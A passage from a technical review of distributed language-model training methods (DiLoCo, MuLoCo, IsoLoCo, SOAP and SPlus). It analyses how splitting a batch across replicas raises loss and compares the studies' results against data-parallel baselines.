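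The first term does not depend on M. With 16 replicas, the second term is 16 times as large as with one replica, and the third is 256 times as large. These later terms are tiny when the learning rate is small relative to the batch, so using a few replicas may barely raise the loss. But together they grow faster and faster as M rises, which fits the measured losses, where each doubling of M raises the loss more than the one before. At H = 1 only the first term exists, so the number of replicas makes no difference.

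Agarwala also proved that, at fixed learning rates, convergence slows as M rises if the curvature is nearly the same in every direction. Dividing the inner learning rate by √M and multiplying the outer one by √M can offset part of this by making each of the coefficients above equal to its value at M = 1. In simulations with a global batch of 64 examples, this rule kept the loss curves for different values of M close together at small learning rates. At larger learning rates the curves separated again, because the learning rates also affect other parts of the dynamics.

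Karimireddy and colleagues recommend a similar change to reduce drift. Smaller inner steps keep the replicas closer together, and a larger outer step makes up for the lost progress.

The regression model does not use AdamW, and the curvature of its loss is constant, whereas a neural network's curvature changes during training. The regression model shows that splitting a fixed batch can add noise even without AdamW or changing curvature, but it does not show how large the effect is in a language model.

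### Adaptive optimizers applied before averaging

With AdamW, the averaged update can differ from the data-parallel one after a single step, because AdamW's first step effectively uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

Suppose that for some weight the full-batch gradient has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, meaning that its mean equals its standard deviation. One replica's gradient has the same mean but a standard deviation √M times as large. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the expected sign of the replica's gradient is

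2Φ(1/√M) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For M = 1 this is 0.68. For M = 64 the replica's gradient has the wrong sign about 45% of the time, and the expected sign is 0.10.

Averaging over more replicas shrinks the update without changing its expected value. A larger outer learning rate can correct for this. The table shows the effect of multiplying the average by √M.

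| Replicas (M) | Expected sign | Mean after multiplying by √M | Variance after multiplying by √M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

Multiplying by √M brings the mean back to slightly above its old value. But it also multiplies the variance by M, which cancels the reduction from averaging over M replicas. At M = 64, the variance is almost twice that of the data-parallel update.

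No single multiplier works for all weights, either. For a weight with a signal-to-noise ratio of 3, the expected sign is almost exactly 1 in data-parallel training, but the rescaled average at M = 64 has a mean of 2.34. This weight now moves 2.9 times as far as the weight with a ratio of 1, compared with 1.5 times as far in data-parallel training. Taking signs is meant to give weights similar step sizes regardless of gradient size, but averaging the signs of very noisy gradients partly undoes this.

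Belilovsky and colleagues analysed the same situation for SPlus, an optimizer that takes signs in rotated coordinates. With M replicas and a signal-to-noise ratio of a, the mean of the rescaled average differs from the data-parallel mean by at most 0.133 × (1 − 1/M) × |a|³. The difference is therefore negligible for weights whose gradients are mostly noise. At a = 0, neither the mean nor the variance differs, however many replicas there are.

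### Mean mismatch and stochastic error

Belilovsky and colleagues also derived a general way to divide up the error, which applies to any inner optimizer and any H. Let Δ be the averaged pseudo-gradient of one round, and let d be the change that data-parallel training with the same inner optimizer and global batch would produce on average over the same H steps. A constant α rescales Δ, so that a mere difference in step length does not count as an error. For any direction q of length 1,

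E[(q·(αΔ − d))²] = (q·b)² + α² × Var(q·Δ), with b = αE[Δ] − d

The first part is the mean mismatch, the amount by which the averaged update is wrong on average. The second is the stochastic error, the update's random variation around its own average from one draw of text to another. In the sign example at M = 64, the mean mismatch is 0.11 and the stochastic error is 0.99.

For Adam, they proved a bound on the mean mismatch after one step. It starts from the fact that the average of several squares is larger than the square of the average. For two replicas with gradients of +3 and −1, the average of the squares is 5, while the square of the average is 1. Adam divides by the root of a running average of squared gradients, so the replicas divide by larger numbers than data-parallel training would. At a fixed global batch, the expected difference in the squares is (M − 1)s². The mean mismatch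 for one weight is at most

(1 − β₂)(M − 1)s² / (2(β₂v)^(3/2)) × (β₁|p| + 3(1 − β₁)|g|)

Here p and v are Adam's running averages of the gradient and of its square before the step, g is the true gradient, and β₁ and β₂ are the shares of the old running averages that Adam keeps at each step. The bound grows in proportion to M − 1, but moving β₂ closer to 1 as M rises can prevent this growth.

The proof assumes that gradients are normally distributed and that the replicas and the data-parallel run start the step with the same running averages. In a real run, each replica's v would already have risen in response to its noisier gradients, and a larger v makes the bound smaller. The bound shows one way Adam's error can grow with M, but it does not prove that the error in a long run grows in proportion to M, or at all.

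To compare the two kinds of error, Belilovsky and colleagues took a partly trained model with 178 million parameters and repeated a 30-step round 40 times with eight replicas on different text. Each time, they also ran data-parallel training on the same text for comparison. They used 16 repetitions to find the noisiest direction in each of 63 weight matrices and the other 24 to measure the errors along it. With AdamW, the squared mean mismatch averaged 19% of the stochastic error along those directions and 6.7% over whole matrices.

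The paper concludes that the stochastic error matters more, but this is uncertain because data-parallel updates are noisy too, and the stochastic error includes noise that would exist without any splitting. In the sign example, 0.53 of the 0.99 is noise of this kind.

The two errors also accumulate differently. Independent random errors partly cancel from round to round, so their squared total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the mismatch always points the same way, its squared total grows with the square of that number. At 19%, such a mismatch would equal the random error after about five rounds, and a full run has about 226. The mismatch probably changes direction during training, but nobody has measured how quickly. The 19% measurement also covers only eight replicas, where the loss gap is still small.

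### How much loss appears without drift

In *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how the averaged update changes as replicas are added. They trained a 416-million-parameter model with data-parallel training, then continued from saved checkpoints for 30 steps with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 replicas at the same global batch size. The more replicas there were, the less the direction of the averaged pseudo-gradient resembled that of a single replica. The similarity fell faster with AdamW than with Muon, a newer optimizer that makes the update to a weight matrix about equally strong in all the directions it covers. Drift, noise and nonlinearity could all have contributed over 30 local steps, and this test cannot separate their effects.

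Belilovsky and colleagues removed drift by setting H = 1. Their replicas averaged their weights after every step, without outer momentum, so they always computed gradients at identical weights. Each replica kept its own optimizer state. With plain SGD as the inner optimizer, the number of replicas would have no effect in this setup.

With AdamW, the loss of the 178-million-parameter model rose 9.6%, from 2.880 in data-parallel training to 3.157 with 64 replicas. The table compares these results with those of Horoi and colleagues for a model of the same size at H = 30. Both groups measured a data-parallel loss of about 2.88.

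| Replicas (M) | H = 1, no outer momentum | H = 30, no outer momentum | H = 30, Nesterov momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.932 | 2.990 | 2.950 |
| 16 | 2.969 | 3.064 | 3.005 |
| 32 | 3.050 | 3.178 | 3.077 |
| 64 | 3.157 | 3.357 | 3.195 |

Synchronizing at every step hardly improves on standard DiLoCo in the last column. At 64 replicas it lowers the loss by only 0.038, although it requires 30 times as many exchanges. Belilovsky and colleagues conclude from a similar comparison that the optimizer and the number of replicas matter far more than the number of local steps.

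That comparison understates the effect of drift, because only the runs at H = 30 had the benefit of outer momentum. Without outer momentum, the extra loss at 64 replicas is 0.277 at H = 1 and 0.476 at H = 30, so about 58% of the extra loss at H = 30 appears without any drift. At eight replicas, the share is about 48%. These shares are rough because they combine two studies. Belilovsky and colleagues also adjusted β₂ to the number of replicas, which Horoi and colleagues did not, so part of the difference between the columns may not come from the longer interval.

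A second comparison counts against drift as the main cause. In the bound of Woodworth and colleagues, M and H have the same effect on the drift term. Horoi and colleagues found that, starting from eight replicas and H = 30, raising H eightfold to 240 increased the loss by 0.058, while raising M eightfold to 64 increased it by 0.245, about four times as much. The bound is a worst case for plain SGD on convex losses, so it need not match these numbers. Still, if drift caused most of the increase in loss from adding replicas, lengthening the interval should have increased the loss by more than 0.058.

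The results at H = 1 also depend heavily on the inner optimizer. With 64 replicas, the loss gap relative to the same optimizer's data-parallel run was 2.1% for SPlus, 5.0% for SOAP (a related optimizer that rescales entries in rotated coordinates instead of taking their signs) and 19.6% for Muon. Muon's gap was smaller at H = 30, at 8.5%. Belilovsky and colleagues suspect that the change of outer optimizer caused the difference, since Muon may benefit more from outer momentum than the others. They tuned the runs with eight and 64 replicas directly but interpolated the settings for 16 and 32.

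### Noise concentrated in a few sensitive directions

To explain the differences between optimizers, Belilovsky and colleagues looked at how the noise in the averaged update is distributed. The same total amount of noise can be spread evenly over all directions in the space of weights or concentrated in a few. They measure the unevenness, or anisotropy, as

a = √(d × tr(C²) / tr(C)² − 1)

where C is the covariance matrix of the noise, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and d is the number of weights examined. The value is zero if the noise has the same variance in every direction. For two weights with variances of 9 and 1, it is 0.8. The share of directions that effectively carry the noise is 1/(1 + a²).

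The noise was measured in models trained with 64 replicas, starting from checkpoints saved about a third of the way through training. Each replica was restored 32 times from its saved weights and optimizer state, then trained on different text each time. The spread of the results in six weight matrices, with 11.4 million entries in total, gave the noise after one step and after 30 steps.

| Inner optimizer | Anisotropy after 1 step | Share of directions | Anisotropy after 30 steps | Share of directions |
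|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 35 | 0.08% | 11 | 0.8% |
| Muon | 3.8 | 6.5% | 3.3 | 8.4% |
| SOAP | 2.3 | 16% | 2.5 | 14% |
| SPlus | 0.43 | 84% | 2.4 | 15% |

AdamW scales each weight separately and doesn't correct for correlations between weights, so noise that pushes many weights at once stays concentrated. AdamW's noise is most uneven after one step, before the replicas have time to drift, and becomes more even over the next 29 steps.

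Concentrated noise raises the loss most where the loss curves steeply, because an error of size ε along a direction with curvature c adds about cε²/2 to the loss. Belilovsky and colleagues found the noisiest direction of one replica's single-step updates and compared the curvature along it with the average curvature along 16 random directions. The table gives the ratio of the two for each inner optimizer, with ranges covering two replicas.

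| Replicas (M) | AdamW | Muon | SOAP | SPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86–170 | 6.4–7.7 | 3.1–3.2 | 1.5–1.6 |
| 64 | 460–730 | 47–100 | 4.2–5.2 | 1.5 |

With AdamW and 64 replicas, an error in the noisiest direction therefore raises the loss several hundred times as much as an equally large error in a random direction. This ratio rises steeply between eight and 64 replicas for AdamW and Muon, but hardly at all for SOAP and SPlus, which also degrade less when the batch is split across replicas. This may help explain why small batches per replica hurt some optimizers more than others, but it does not show how much of the loss gap the noise causes. Estimating that would require combining the curvature with the amount of noise in every direction, and the ratio does not include the amount of noise.

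Muon does not fit the explanation well. After one step, its noise was spread much more evenly than AdamW's and its noisiest direction had a far lower curvature ratio, yet its loss gap at H = 1 was about twice as large. Evenly spread noise therefore does not guarantee a small loss gap, at least without outer momentum.

The theory behind these measurements also mostly covers single steps. Belilovsky and colleagues proved that, under idealized conditions, SOAP and SPlus spread the noise of one step evenly. Over 30 steps, however, noise from one step can be correlated with noise from later steps, so the total can be uneven even if each step's noise is even. SPlus's anisotropy, for example, rises from 0.43 to 2.4. Each optimizer was also measured on its own trained model at a single point in training, so some of the differences may reflect the state each model had reached rather than how the optimizer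 treats noise.

Horoi and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect by changing the averaged update and training with the result. Each weight matrix's update is a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength (its singular value). In standard DiLoCo with eight replicas, they cut every above-average strength down to the average before the outer step, and the loss fell from 2.950 to 2.894. Raising the below-average strengths to the average instead lowered it only to 2.931, and doing both lowered it to 2.889, so most of the gain came from weakening a few dominant directions.

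Part of that gain does not come from splitting, because making all the strengths equal lowered the loss by 0.027 even with a single replica. The reduction was 0.061 with eight replicas and 0.195 with 128. The dominant directions therefore do more damage as replicas are added, and a developer can limit that damage without synchronizing more often.

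## Optimizers and averaging rules that lose less

Several changes to DiLoCo reduce the degradation from splitting training across sites without adding communication between them. Belilovsky and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model with 96 replicas. Standard DiLoCo's final loss was 15.4% higher than that of the best data-parallel run, while the best alternative's was 3.9% higher.

Three of the remedies replace the inner optimizer, AdamW, with Muon, SOAP or SPlus. IsoLoCo instead reshapes the averaged update before the outer step. A smaller change keeps AdamW but adjusts one of its settings according to the number of replicas.

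### Muon as the inner optimizer

Thérien and colleagues put Muon in place of AdamW and called the result MuLoCo. AdamW scales each weight separately, while Muon treats a weight matrix as a whole. It keeps a running sum of gradients, P ← βP + G, where G is the newest gradient. The singular value decomposition writes this matrix as

P = UΣVᵀ

where U and V hold a set of directions and Σ holds their strengths, the singular values. Muon discards Σ and moves the weights along UVᵀ, so every direction gets the same strength.

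Computing the decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates it with matrix multiplications, which AI chips do quickly. It repeats one operation five times, and each repetition changes every singular value s to

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

For example, Muon changes the strengths of two directions from 0.1 and 0.01 to about 0.71 and 0.70. Both are still below 1, but the tenfold difference between them has almost disappeared. Muon updates only the matrices inside the model's layers. AdamW still updates the other parameters, such as the embeddings that turn tokens into numbers.

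Muon makes the directions in an update about equally strong, which should help when many replicas average their updates. Under AdamW, each update has a few very strong directions that differ between replicas, so averaging cancels much of them. Thérien and colleagues summed the largest 5% of singular values before and after averaging. The amount lost in averaging grew with the number of replicas under AdamW and shrank under Muon. The length of individual steps also varied erratically between replicas under AdamW, giving some steps too much influence on the average, while Muon's steps were all nearly the same length. They note that these measurements are consistent with their explanation but do not prove a causal link.

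Muon needs less memory than AdamW and takes about as long per training step. It stores one running value per weight where AdamW stores two, so by the MuLoCo paper's count, MuLoCo needs three copies of the parameters in memory and DiLoCo needs four. In a test with a 3.1-billion-parameter model and four replicas, a step took 2.85 seconds with Muon and 2.82 with AdamW.

The table shows the final losses for two of the five tuned model sizes. Each gap is relative to data-parallel training with the same inner optimizer. The baseline losses are 2.641 (Muon) and 2.682 (AdamW) for the smaller model, and 2.128 (Muon) and 2.145 (AdamW) for the larger one.

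| Replicas (M) | MuLoCo, 416M | DiLoCo, 416M | MuLoCo, 3.1B | DiLoCo, 3.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.638 (−0.1%) | 2.650 (−1.2%) | 2.122 (−0.3%) | 2.136 (−0.4%) |
| 2 | 2.642 (0.0%) | 2.668 (−0.5%) | 2.127 (−0.1%) | 2.155 (+0.5%) |
| 4 | 2.651 (+0.4%) | 2.697 (+0.6%) | 2.139 (+0.5%) | 2.166 (+1.0%) |
| 8 | 2.659 (+0.7%) | 2.734 (+1.9%) | 2.155 (+1.3%) | 2.181 (+1.7%) |
| 16 | 2.713 (+2.8%) | 2.808 (+4.7%) | 2.165 (+1.7%) | 2.215 (+3.3%) |

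MuLoCo had a lower loss than DiLoCo in every row, and with eight or 16 replicas it also had a smaller gap at all five model sizes. At 16 replicas, its gap was about half to two-thirds of DiLoCo's.

Thérien and colleagues tuned the global batch separately for each M, as Charles and colleagues did. For the 3.1-billion-parameter model, the best batch was about 4 million tokens for MuLoCo with 16 replicas and about 1 million for data-parallel Muon, so each replica's batch was a quarter of the data-parallel batch. With a constant global batch, it would have been a sixteenth, and the gap would probably have been larger.

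Muon's smaller rise in loss did not bring a smaller fall in benchmark scores. Over seven multiple-choice tests, the 3.1-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4% with data-parallel Muon and 54.5% with MuLoCo at 16 replicas, a fall of 2.9 points. With AdamW, the average fell by 2.2 points, from 55.6% with data-parallel training to 53.3% with DiLoCo at 16 replicas, so MuLoCo still scored higher than DiLoCo. More than a third of Muon's fall came from MMLU, where only the runs with Muon or a single replica scored clearly above the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

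### Flattening the averaged update

IsoLoCo applies a similar idea to the outer step. Horoi and colleagues took the idea from model merging, where developers combine several models that started from the same weights and then learned different tasks. This resembles averaging DiLoCo's replicas at the end of a round.

One experiment compared five merging rules with eight replicas and no outer momentum. Plain averaging gave a loss of 2.990. Two rules that drop some entries in each update did slightly worse, at 2.993 and 2.997. The best rule, Iso-C, reached 2.929. It decomposes the combined update into UΣVᵀ and replaces each singular value with the mean of them all, so singular values of 9, 2 and 1 would each become 4. IsoLoCo is Iso-C with Nesterov momentum, which lowered the loss to 2.889.

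Muon sets all strengths to about the same fixed value at every inner step, whereas IsoLoCo acts only once per round and keeps the average strength of the update. When Horoi and colleagues used Muon's scaling in the outer step instead, the loss rose to 3.005, worse than standard DiLoCo.

In the earlier clipping test, most of the gain came from weakening a few dominant directions. Those directions do more damage as replicas are added, and the benefit grows with M as expected. The table shows gaps relative to data-parallel AdamW.

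| Replicas (M) | IsoLoCo loss, 178M | IsoLoCo gap | DiLoCo gap | IsoLoCo loss, 512M | IsoLoCo gap | DiLoCo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.842 | −1.4% | −0.4% | 2.589 | −1.7% | −0.1% |
| 2 | 2.852 | −1.0% | 0.0% | 2.593 | −1.5% | +0.2% |
| 4 | 2.864 | −0.6% | +1.0% | 2.599 | −1.3% | +0.8% |
| 8 | 2.889 | +0.3% | +2.4% | 2.610 | −0.9% | +1.6% |
| 16 | 2.930 | +1.7% | +4.3% | 2.628 | −0.2% | +2.8% |
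| 32 | 2.992 | +3.9% | +6.8% | 2.676 | +1.6% | +5.1% |
| 64 | 3.062 | +6.3% | +10.9% | 2.716 | +3.2% | +8.7% |
| 128 | 3.160 | +9.7% | +16.5% | | | |

At 128 replicas, IsoLoCo reduces the gap to data-parallel AdamW from DiLoCo's 16.5% to 9.7%. A single large site could also get part of this improvement, because IsoLoCo beats data-parallel AdamW by 1.4% even with one replica. From one replica to 128, loss rises by 11.2% with IsoLoCo and 16.9% with DiLoCo, so by this measure IsoLoCo removes about a third of the increase.

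IsoLoCo needs one decomposition per weight matrix per round and no additional optimizer state. Horoi and colleagues also built a version that replaces the exact decomposition with the same kind of approximation Muon uses. This made the whole run about 15% faster, but the final loss was 2.902 instead of 2.889.

Tuning may be the larger problem. As the number of replicas rose from eight to 128, the best inner learning rate for the smaller model fell from 0.00138 to 0.000122, and the best outer learning rate rose from 1.8 to 9.8. Both changes are in the direction of Agarwala's rule of smaller inner steps and larger outer ones. A developer who added replicas but kept the settings for eight would probably get a worse result than the table shows.

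Combining Muon with IsoLoCo lowers the loss further, although their gains overlap because both even out the strengths of the directions in an update. At 128 replicas, the combination reached a loss of about 3.13, which is 0.9% lower than IsoLoCo with AdamW and 1.6% lower than MuLoCo, but still 8.7% higher than data-parallel AdamW.

### A longer memory for Adam

AdamW updates its running average of squared gradients at every step by v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g². The weight of an old gradient in v halves every ln 2 / (−ln β₂) steps. For β₂ = 0.95, the value Horoi and colleagues used, this half-life is 13.5 steps.

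With eight replicas and a global batch of 524,288 tokens, each replica processes about 886,000 tokens in 13.5 steps. With 64 replicas, each processes only 111,000, so its estimate of v is based on an eighth as much text and is noisier.

Belilovsky and colleagues adapted a rule that Marek and colleagues published in 2025 for training with very small batches. It keeps the half-life constant in tokens rather than in steps:

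β₂(M) = β₂(M₀)^(M₀/M)

Here M₀ is a number of replicas for which a good value is already known. If 0.95 works well at eight replicas, the rule gives 0.95^(8/64) = 0.9936 at 64 and 0.9968 at 128. The half-life at 64 replicas is 108 steps, which is again 886,000 tokens. The longer memory also stops their bound on Adam's mean mismatch from growing in proportion to M.

The change requires no extra memory or computation. Belilovsky and colleagues tested it on the 512-million-parameter model with 64 replicas, keeping all other settings that had worked best with eight replicas. It lowered DiLoCo's loss from 2.884 to 2.849 and IsoLoCo's from 2.734 to 2.702, about 1.2% in each case.

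Ordinary tuning can produce some of the same gain. When Horoi and colleagues tuned the other settings for 64 replicas but left β₂ at 0.95, they got losses of 2.863 with DiLoCo and 2.716 with IsoLoCo. Raising β₂ improves on those losses by only about 0.5%. That is still worthwhile for a change to one number, and retuning the other settings with the new β₂ might lower the loss further.

With the rule, IsoLoCo also beats MuLoCo at 64 replicas, 2.702 to 2.738, even though it still uses AdamW as its inner optimizer. A developer with an AdamW training system could therefore get most of the benefit of a new inner optimizer by changing the outer step and β₂.

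### SOAP and SPlus

SOAP and SPlus come closer to whitening the noise, which means spreading it evenly over all directions so that less of it falls where the loss curves steeply. Both build on Shampoo, an older optimizer that tracks how the entries of a gradient vary together.

For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, the optimizer keeps running averages of two products of the gradient G:

- L, the average of GGᵀ, which has m rows and m columns
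- R, the average of GᵀG, which has n rows and n columns

The eigenvectors of L and R, collected in matrices Q_L and Q_R, define rotated coordinates in which the entries of the gradient are roughly uncorrelated. SOAP rotates the running average of gradients P into these coordinates, giving P̃ = Q_LᵀPQ_R. It then scales each entry as Adam would and rotates the result back:

U = Q_L (P̃ / √V) Q_Rᵀ

V is the running average of the squared entries of the rotated gradient, and the division is entry by entry. SPlus replaces the division with a sign, so each rotated entry becomes +1 or −1:

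U = Q_L sign(P̃) Q_Rᵀ

Belilovsky and colleagues used a simplified SPlus that leaves out the averaging of weights over time in the original.

SPlus has an advantage when batches are small, because it does not use V. SOAP has to estimate V from each replica's small batches. If the estimate for one entry is half the true variance, the noise SOAP passes on for that entry has twice the variance it should have. SPlus avoids this error by taking the sign of each entry, but this also discards the entry's size. This may be why SPlus does worse than SOAP in data-parallel training, where estimates of V are more accurate.

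Both optimizers need a lot of memory. For a square weight matrix, L and R together hold twice as many numbers as the matrix. For the 1,536 by 5,440 feed-forward matrices in the 512-million-parameter model, full versions of L and R would hold almost four times as many. If the optimizer also stores the eigenvectors, they take up as much space as L and R. AdamW, by comparison, keeps two running averages per weight.

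A large site can divide this memory and the extra computation among its chips, but the usual way of dividing an optimizer's state cuts weight matrices into pieces, and a chip with only a piece cannot compute these methods' updates. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes a system that assigns whole layers to different chips instead. The resulting traffic stays on the fast links inside a site. A replica on a few chips would have less room for the extra state, so these optimizers are better suited to training split among data centres than among small machines.

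The results below are for the 512-million-parameter model, with H = 30 and Nesterov momentum in the outer step. The numbers in brackets are gaps relative to the same optimizer's data-parallel run, calculated from the rounded losses.

| Inner optimizer | Data-parallel | M = 8 | M = 16 | M = 32 | M = 64 | M = 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 (0.6%) | 2.598 (1.4%) | 2.618 (2.1%) | 2.649 (3.4%) | 2.676 (4.4%) |
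| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 (0.0%) | 2.618 (0.3%) | 2.625 (0.6%) | 2.646 (1.4%) | 2.663 (2.0%) |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 (1.1%) | 2.637 (2.0%) | 2.677 (3.5%) | 2.738 (5.9%) | 2.787 (7.8%) |
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 (1.7%) | 2.726 (3.0%) | 2.785 (5.3%) | 2.881 (8.9%) | 2.958 (11.8%) |

SOAP has the lowest loss up to 32 replicas, and SPlus has the lowest at 96. At 64, their losses differ by only 0.003, too little to say which is better. Belilovsky and colleagues tuned the runs with 8, 64 and 96 replicas directly but derived the settings for 16 and 32 from those runs, so the losses at these two replica counts may be slightly too high.

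The choice of optimizer matters more as the number of replicas grows. In data-parallel training, SOAP's loss is 0.083 lower than AdamW's. At 96 replicas, SPlus's loss is 0.295 lower than AdamW's. Loss rises each time the number of replicas doubles, and these increases grow more slowly with SOAP than with AdamW. Over successive doublings from eight to 64 replicas, AdamW's loss rises by 0.035, 0.059 and 0.096, while SOAP's rises by 0.019, 0.020 and 0.031.

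The ranking was nearly the same for the 178-million-parameter model. With 64 replicas, the gap relative to each optimizer's own data-parallel run was 3.1% for SPlus, 4.8% for SOAP, 8.0% for Shampoo, 8.5% for Muon and about 11% for AdamW. SPlus was slightly ahead of SOAP with 16 or more replicas, and the two tied at eight with a loss of 2.851. For SPlus, that was 0.002 lower than the loss of its own data-parallel run. Belilovsky and colleagues suggest that averaging signs from several replicas works like a majority vote, which can be more reliable than one sign taken from the whole batch.

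The AdamW row probably overstates the gap. Belilovsky and colleagues say they used the longer memory for every optimizer with a β₂, but their table gives 2.881 for AdamW at 64 replicas, and their separate test of the rule reached 2.849. Horoi and colleagues got 2.863 without the rule. AdamW's true gap at 64 replicas is therefore nearer 8% than 9%, which barely changes its distance from SOAP and SPlus.

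### Which data-parallel run to compare with

Belilovsky and colleagues emphasize that the loss of SPlus with 96 replicas is only 2.1% above that of its own data-parallel run (the table's 2.0% differs because of rounding). But a single site could train a better model with SOAP, which reaches a data-parallel loss of 2.563, compared with 2.610 for SPlus at the same model size and number of tokens. The loss of SPlus with 96 replicas is 3.9% higher than that of data-parallel SOAP.

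The table shows how much the choice of baseline changes the gap for the 512-million-parameter model with 64 replicas. IsoLoCo's own baseline is data-parallel AdamW.

| Method, 64 replicas | Loss | Gap to own data-parallel run | Gap to data-parallel AdamW (2.646) | Gap to data-parallel SOAP (2.563) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (AdamW) | 2.881 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 12.4% |
| MuLoCo (Muon) | 2.738 | 5.9% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
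| IsoLoCo with longer memory | 2.702 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| SOAP | 2.649 | 3.4% | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| SPlus | 2.646 | 1.4% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Comparing an optimizer with its own baseline shows how sensitive it is to splitting. This is the right comparison for a researcher who wants to know why splitting hurts, or for a developer who has to keep a particular optimizer. However, ranking optimizers by their gap from baseline can mislead. IsoLoCo has a smaller gap than SOAP but a clearly higher loss, because its baseline is weaker.

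Data-parallel AdamW is the conventional method. A developer who switched from AdamW at one site to SPlus at 64 would get an equally good model, which is relevant to whether a network of small sites could match an existing model. But the comparison does not show that splitting training across sites preserves model quality, because SPlus would also have improved the model at the single site.

Under a facility size cap, a developer's loss from having to split training is the gap between the best split run and the best data-parallel run, since the developer would choose the best available method with or without the cap. For the 512-million-parameter model, that gap is 0.6% at eight replicas, 1.4% at 16, 2.1% at 32, 3.2% at 64 and 3.9% at 96. SOAP gives the best split run up to 32 replicas and SPlus after that. For the 178-million-parameter model, the gap is 1.2% at eight replicas, 1.8% at 16,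 2.9% at 32 and 4.5% at 64.

These numbers do not support the statement by Belilovsky and colleagues that SOAP or SPlus keeps the degradation below 3% with more than 50 replicas. At 64 replicas, only SPlus on the larger model stays below 3%, and only when compared with its own baseline. Compared with the best data-parallel run, neither optimizer stays below 3% at either model size.

Even the gap between the best runs may be too small, because the data-parallel runs were tuned less. Belilovsky and colleagues tuned only the learning rate for the data-parallel runs, but tuned both learning rates and the outer momentum for the split runs. By also tuning weight decay, Horoi and colleagues got a data-parallel AdamW loss of 2.633 for the same model, 0.5% lower than Belilovsky and colleagues got. If data-parallel SOAP improved by as much and the split runs did not improve, the gap would rise from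 0.6% to 1.1% at eight replicas and from 3.9% to 4.4% at 96.

The batch size may also favour the split runs. All runs of the 512-million-parameter model used about 2 million tokens per step. Thérien and colleagues found that data-parallel training did best with about 1 million tokens per step at 416 million parameters and half a million at 914 million. A single large site could also use the outer step. Belilovsky and colleagues did not test one replica with an outer step, so their results don't show how much SOAP or SPlus would gain from it.

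### How far the results carry

Most of the large reductions come from small models. The results for SOAP and SPlus stop at 512 million parameters. Horoi and colleagues tested IsoLoCo on models of up to 1 billion parameters, but at that size they used only eight replicas, and the loss fell from 2.450 to 2.421. Thérien and colleagues tested MuLoCo on the largest models, with tuned runs up to 3.1 billion parameters and an untuned run at 15 billion, but they used at most 16 replicas. None of the three studies tests a model of several billion parameters with dozens of replicas.

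Horoi and colleagues attribute the limits of their study to the computing resources available in academia. The MuLoCo study had more resources, with over 2,200 training runs and a lead author working at Meta. All the models in the three studies are dense, meaning that every token uses all the weights. Many of the largest language models instead use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the experts. Splitting the batch across replicas might affect their gradients differently, since each expert processes only part of a replica's already small batch.

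Most runs also synchronized every 30 steps (H = 30), and a remedy that works well at that interval may help less at longer ones. With eight replicas, IsoLoCo's loss was 2.1% lower than DiLoCo's at H = 30 but only 0.6% lower at H = 240, while MuLoCo's advantage stayed about the same up to H = 240. Results for SOAP and SPlus cover only H = 1 and H = 30, so it is unclear whether they would keep their lead when slow links allow an exchange only every few hundred steps.

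The three studies are not independent, because Benjamin Thérien and Eugene Belilovsky co-wrote all of them. They do partly replicate each other. For the 178-million-parameter model, Horoi and colleagues and Belilovsky and colleagues got DiLoCo losses within 0.5% of each other at every replica count that both tested. The SOAP and SPlus results date from October 2026, and no other group seems to have repeated them yet.

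Other recent work focuses on the training settings. *AutoLoCo* (2026) keeps AdamW and DiLoCo's averaging but varies the synchronization interval, outer learning rate and outer momentum during training. *DistP* (2026) studies how to transfer settings to larger runs without a new search. This would be useful with many replicas, because the best learning rates can differ tenfold from those for a few replicas and each full-scale trial takes a lot of compute.

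## How model size, batch size and synchronization interval change the loss

A developer training a large model across many sites would use a bigger model and a bigger batch than most of the experiments above, and would probably synchronize less often than every 30 steps. The loss gap shrinks as models grow, at least up to a few billion parameters, and widens as the synchronization interval gets longer. It is less certain whether a bigger batch also shrinks the gap, and the answer affects how well results from the small experiments with 64 or 128 replicas apply to large training runs.

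### Model size

Charles and colleagues found that, with eight replicas, the gap to data-parallel training shrank with every increase in model size, from 3.9% at 35 million parameters to 1.1% at 2.4 billion. Each doubling of model size cut the gap by about a fifth on average. The table shows the gap for most of their models. For the two largest, they predicted the settings from smaller models instead of searching for the best ones.

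| Parameters | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 4 | M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35M | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 90M | −0.1% | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 180M | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 335M | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3B | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4B | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4B | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |
| 10B | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

Charles and colleagues also used the tuned models, up to 2.4 billion parameters, to fit a curve of the form L ≈ A × N^(−a) for each number of replicas, where N is the number of parameters. The last column below, calculated from their fits, gives the model size at which the DiLoCo curve meets the data-parallel one.

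| Method | A | a | Curves meet at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 18.129 | 0.0953 | |
| DiLoCo, M = 1 | 18.363 | 0.0961 | under 0.1 billion |
| DiLoCo, M = 2 | 18.768 | 0.0969 | 2.5 billion |
| DiLoCo, M = 4 | 19.762 | 0.0992 | 4 billion |
| DiLoCo, M = 8 | 21.051 | 0.1018 | 10 billion |

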